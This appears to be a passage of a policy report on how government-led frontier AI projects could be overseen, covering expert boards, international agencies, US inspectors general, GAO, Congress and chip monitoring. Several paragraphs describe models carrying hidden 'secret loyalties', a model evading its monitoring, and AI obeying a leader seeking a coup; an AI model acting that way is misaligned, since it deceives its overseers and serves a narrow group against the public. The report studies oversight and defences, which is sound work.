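The board would be civilian-led and made up of technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them the same way as members of the nuclear safety board, but giving them binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. Their authority would cover technical safety but not, for instance, how to negotiate with China after a pause.

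Choosing the experts would be difficult. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so the plan warns against treating a long list of machine learning papers as a qualification. This warning is sensible, but a president could justify replacing a board chosen for its knowledge of catastrophic risk by calling it biased towards caution.

The plan would require a supermajority for the most consequential votes, which could solve the problem of empty seats. Suppose the board has five seats and the law requires four-fifths of the vote to start a large training run. If that means four-fifths of all seats, a president who leaves two seats empty blocks the run. If it means four-fifths of sitting members, a president who leaves four seats empty needs to persuade just one person. The nuclear safety board lost much of its power when it lost its quorum,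 but an AI board would keep its veto if the law counted all seats. The plan does not specify how to count empty seats, so Congress would need to decide.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for "two keys" on irreversible decisions, such as letting a system act faster than people can respond. It also argues that contracts can bind only developers who agree to them, and that lasting oversight requires a statute. A statute is especially important for a government project, because a later executive order can abolish a board that an earlier one created.

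The plan's most unusual feature is its limit on AI-driven research. If AI researchers made the project 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. A team of 20 reviewers would have to grow to 600, or the project would have to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up but does not give a number. AI tools could do some of the reviewing, which would allow a higher limit, but somebody would have to check those tools. The board would be a better judge of this than the project's managers, who would gain from the extra speed.

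### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would partly check one another:

- National regulators would require notice, and eventually approval, of large training runs. They would also audit data centres and could block a model's release.
- An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. It would also promote AI and share its benefits.
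- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs.

The national regulators would inspect developers in their own countries. The international agency would monitor developers and data centres directly and check whether countries met its standards. It could also oversee the allied partnership and the companies or public bodies licensed to run its models. Inside the partnership, the US government would probably notify and consult the other governments but make the decisions itself. Rival countries might receive redacted risk assessments and, later, carry out inspections like those in arms control.

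The agency's weak point is its membership. Belfield thinks it would more likely consist of US allies without China, so many of the governments running the agency would also own part of the project it inspected. This is still better than oversight by one government, since a Dutch or Japanese inspector doesn't answer to the American president. But all of these governments would lose out from a delay and be embarrassed by a scandal.

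The chip agreement would put pressure on developers that need imported chips, such as Humain and G42, but much less on the allied project. The United States leads the export controls and would lead the project, so it would be unlikely to cut off its own supply. Its allies have some leverage over it, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. However, Belfield doubts that East Asian governments could risk losing the American military protection they depend on.

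National regulation could weaken over time too. If the partnership succeeded, it might absorb most private frontier projects and get first claim on new chips. The American regulator would then mainly be inspecting a developer that its own government led.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. A national project comes first on security and last on avoiding conflict, races and misuse by its owners. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The best reason given for preferring an allied project to a national one is that partners would have to tell each other when a large training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, which would make a run harder to hide.

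### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether governments should merge the existing developers at all. It tentatively concludes that merging them would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

One argument is that merging AGI companies into a single project would weaken oversight. When several companies develop AGI, each has experts who can recognise wrongdoing at the others and a commercial reason to expose it. A merged project would have fewer such critics. It could adopt transparency rules, limit political lobbying and give other companies the right to sell services based on its models. But its leaders could reverse these rules, whereas competitors do not need their permission to operate.

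Competition also makes developers hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain such a race, and that merging the companies might intensify the race with China. Both points are plausible, and nobody has enough evidence to say which effect would be larger.

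Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that a national project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, but they rate it as high-risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They also rate lightly regulated private development as high-risk for loss of control, so their objection to state ownership is mainly about war and political power. They consider both paths unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt frontier AI development.

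Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines projects that several governments would run together, and presents this mostly as unfinished research. It considers as one model Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5%. Under a similar rule for an AI project, the US government could block a training run on its own but would need support from other partners to approve one.

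### Small groups and secret loyalties

An overseer of a government AI project also has to consider that the project's leaders may want to use it against their own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this risk. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems do the work of these people, the leader needs fewer of them, and those who remain have less power to refuse.

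Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in December 2024, when some military commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. An AI system trained to obey the president might have carried them out. The article therefore supports research on AI that follows the law as well as its instructions, along with rules that limit how much autonomous force one person can command.

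A developer could also give a model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and more than one institution to have access to the most powerful systems. Checking for a secret loyalty probably requires access to the training data and process, because ordinary tests may never reveal one that is well hidden. Several overseers with security clearances and different employers would be harder to deceive or recruit than one.

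Forethought also wants the government to keep full logs of its AI use as official records, with software that reports suspicious behaviour directly to a court or a congressional committee. Its proposals would also make it easier for whistleblowers in national security work to talk to Congress. For a government-led project, it suggests outside audits, a board representing several interests, and a sunset clause, which would end the project unless lawmakers renewed it. The automatic reports seem especially valuable because no manager would have to decide to send them. However, the government would run the computers that produce the logs, so the court or committee would need its own technical staff to notice missing records.

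### America's existing watchdogs

Existing bodies in the United States could investigate a government developer under current law. Large federal departments have an *inspector general*, who audits the department from within, takes complaints from staff and can demand records. Inspectors general report to Congress, but they cannot order a department to stop anything.

An inspector general's legal powers depend on where a project is based. The defence secretary can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be told. The energy secretary has no equivalent power, so an AI project at a national laboratory would be somewhat easier to audit than one at the Pentagon.

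Inspectors general have lost much of their independence since President Trump returned to office. On 24 January 2025, he dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice (Vincent 2026, *Corruption*). The Pentagon's inspector general was among them (Shane 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, but did not reinstate the eight former officials who had sued.

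Later changes affected the offices as well as their leaders:

- Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers from both parties feared new policies would discourage whistleblowers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to end anonymous complaints.
- Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, put the number of dismissals at nearly 20. The administration had also held back money for the council that coordinates inspectors general.
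- By July 2026 the average office in a Cabinet department had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024 and was producing fewer oversight reports, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

One acting inspector general was more positive and praised the administration's focus on fraud (Newhouse, *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time to be in*, 2026). An inspector general's office can do useful work on fraud, but an auditor looking for false invoices won't necessarily notice that a model has evaded its monitoring.

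The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it belongs to Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them without Congress. House Republicans proposed cutting its budget roughly in half for 2026, but Congress kept funding about level. GAO can sue an agency for records, except those the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It rarely sues, and a judge dismissed its first such lawsuit, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, in 2002. It would also need more AI specialists to judge a safety case.

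The Pentagon's test office, which Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its director must report to Congress before a major weapon goes into full production, but the Pentagon can still produce the weapon after a bad report. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46. The office might test a weapon that used a government AI model, but a laboratory that trained a model without buying a weapons system would probably fall outside its remit.

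Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers. They can summon officials, hold secret hearings and recommend cutting off a project's money. Members also have constitutional protection for what they say in Congress, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read from the secret Pentagon Papers in 1971. But the majority party controls most investigations and may not want to embarrass a president of its own party.

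A committee also has to know that there is something to investigate, and secrecy evidently limits legislative oversight even in democracies. During the Second World War, the Roosevelt administration hid the atomic bomb project from nearly all of Congress. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) finds the same lack of legislative review in three cyber operations attributed to the United States, Russia and China. It reports, for example, that no congressional committee received a briefing before the United States used Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The US government has never formally acknowledged Stuxnet, so outsiders can't fully verify who knew about it.

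### How the designs compare

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) combines an oversight body's independence and legal authority in one score. The table below separates the two because an independent body can lack power, as the nuclear safety board does. The table uses the five features drawn from older government programmes.

"Strong" means that neither the project's managers nor the head of government could easily remove the feature. "Partial" means that the head of government could remove it but the managers couldn't, or that the feature has large exceptions. "Weak" means that the managers could remove it. The scores are based on what the law or proposal provides, so actual performance may be worse.

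| Overseer | Appointment | Budget | Access | Publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding expert board | Partial | Not specified | Strong | Not specified | Strong |
| Special inspector general | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Belfield's international agency | Strong | Not specified | Partial | Not specified | Partial, through chip supplies |
| Allied governments in a joint project | Strong | Strong | Partial | Not specified | Partial, by withdrawing |
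| Existing inspectors general | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Government Accountability Office | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Congressional committees | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial, with the rest of Congress |
| Pentagon test office | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | None |

No single overseer does well on every criterion, but a combination might. The expert board could stop dangerous work, and GAO could audit both the project and the board and report to Congress. The main gap in the proposals is public disclosure. They cover how warnings should reach leaders in much more detail than how the public would learn that leaders had ignored one.

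### Does public ownership make oversight easier?

A government AI project is arguably easier to oversee than a private one. It has no shareholders and no need to protect trade secrets from competitors. Journalists can file freedom of information requests with the Energy Department but not with OpenAI. Voters can remove a president who takes reckless risks, and lawmakers vote on the budget. Apertus is an example of how open a public developer can be when it has little to hide.

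The case is much weaker for a powerful model with military uses. A court or legislature can usually override a company's trade secret claim, because the company does not decide whether its own claim is valid. When a government classifies information about its own project, the executive branch both claims secrecy and decides whether the claim is valid. Freedom of information laws also exempt classified material, and a government project may have no outside regulator.

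In a public-private partnership, the government could classify the test results, and its corporate partners could claim that the remaining documents contain trade secrets. Lawmakers could prevent some of this secrecy by making publication a condition of the contract before the project starts.

Public ownership makes oversight easier mostly when the project is civilian and its results are not very dangerous. As a model becomes more capable, outsiders have more reason to want information about it, but the security services also have more reason to restrict that information. Elected leaders would have more control over the project, but an overseer also needs to check that control.

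### What a monarchy or one-party state could offer

Most of these designs depend on a legislature that can defy the executive, courts that can enforce its laws and a press that can report violations. Copying the American expert board into Saudi or Chinese law would achieve little if the ruler could replace its members at will, though such a board might still catch managers who hid problems from the ruler. China's Communist Party has internal investigators who can bring down a minister, but they answer to the leadership and so cannot check it.

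A government like this could still make credible promises if breaking them would harm it or if foreigners would quickly notice. The UAE did this with nuclear power. In 2009 it promised not to enrich uranium and agreed to more intrusive international inspections. It hired William Travers, a former senior manager at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to run its new regulator. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, chaired an advisory board that published its reviews.

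The UAE's state-owned nuclear company planned to start its first reactor in 2017, but the regulator did not license it until February 2020, partly because the operating staff were not ready. This suggests a regulator in a monarchy can make a state company wait, but it does not prove that the regulator could have defied the rulers, who may have preferred a delay to an accident. The UAE also needed foreign reactors, fuel and American approval, so it had strong reasons to reassure outsiders.

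Abu Dhabi could offer something similar for G42. Foreign inspectors could work at the company under a contract that let them publish a short statement every three months on whether they had received the access they requested. The company could deposit money in a foreign bank and forfeit it if arbitrators abroad found that it had denied the inspectors access. The ruler could still expel the inspectors, but customers and chip suppliers would know that he had done so.

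China is less likely to accept foreign inspectors, but a Chinese state company could publish a digital fingerprint of its test records each day. This would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the company later handed over altered records, they would not match the fingerprint. The method would not detect records that staff had falsified from the start. Releasing a model's weights is a stronger but riskier commitment, because it is permanent.

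A hidden second model would be the hardest thing for any of these arrangements to detect, but monitoring the chips would help. The chips that the US government approved for G42 in 2025 could do enough computation to reach California's threshold for a frontier model in about 33 days. If inspectors could account for 90% of the chips' working time, a secret project using the rest would need about 330 days. Inspectors would then have much longer to notice the project, provided the government had no other chips unknown to them.
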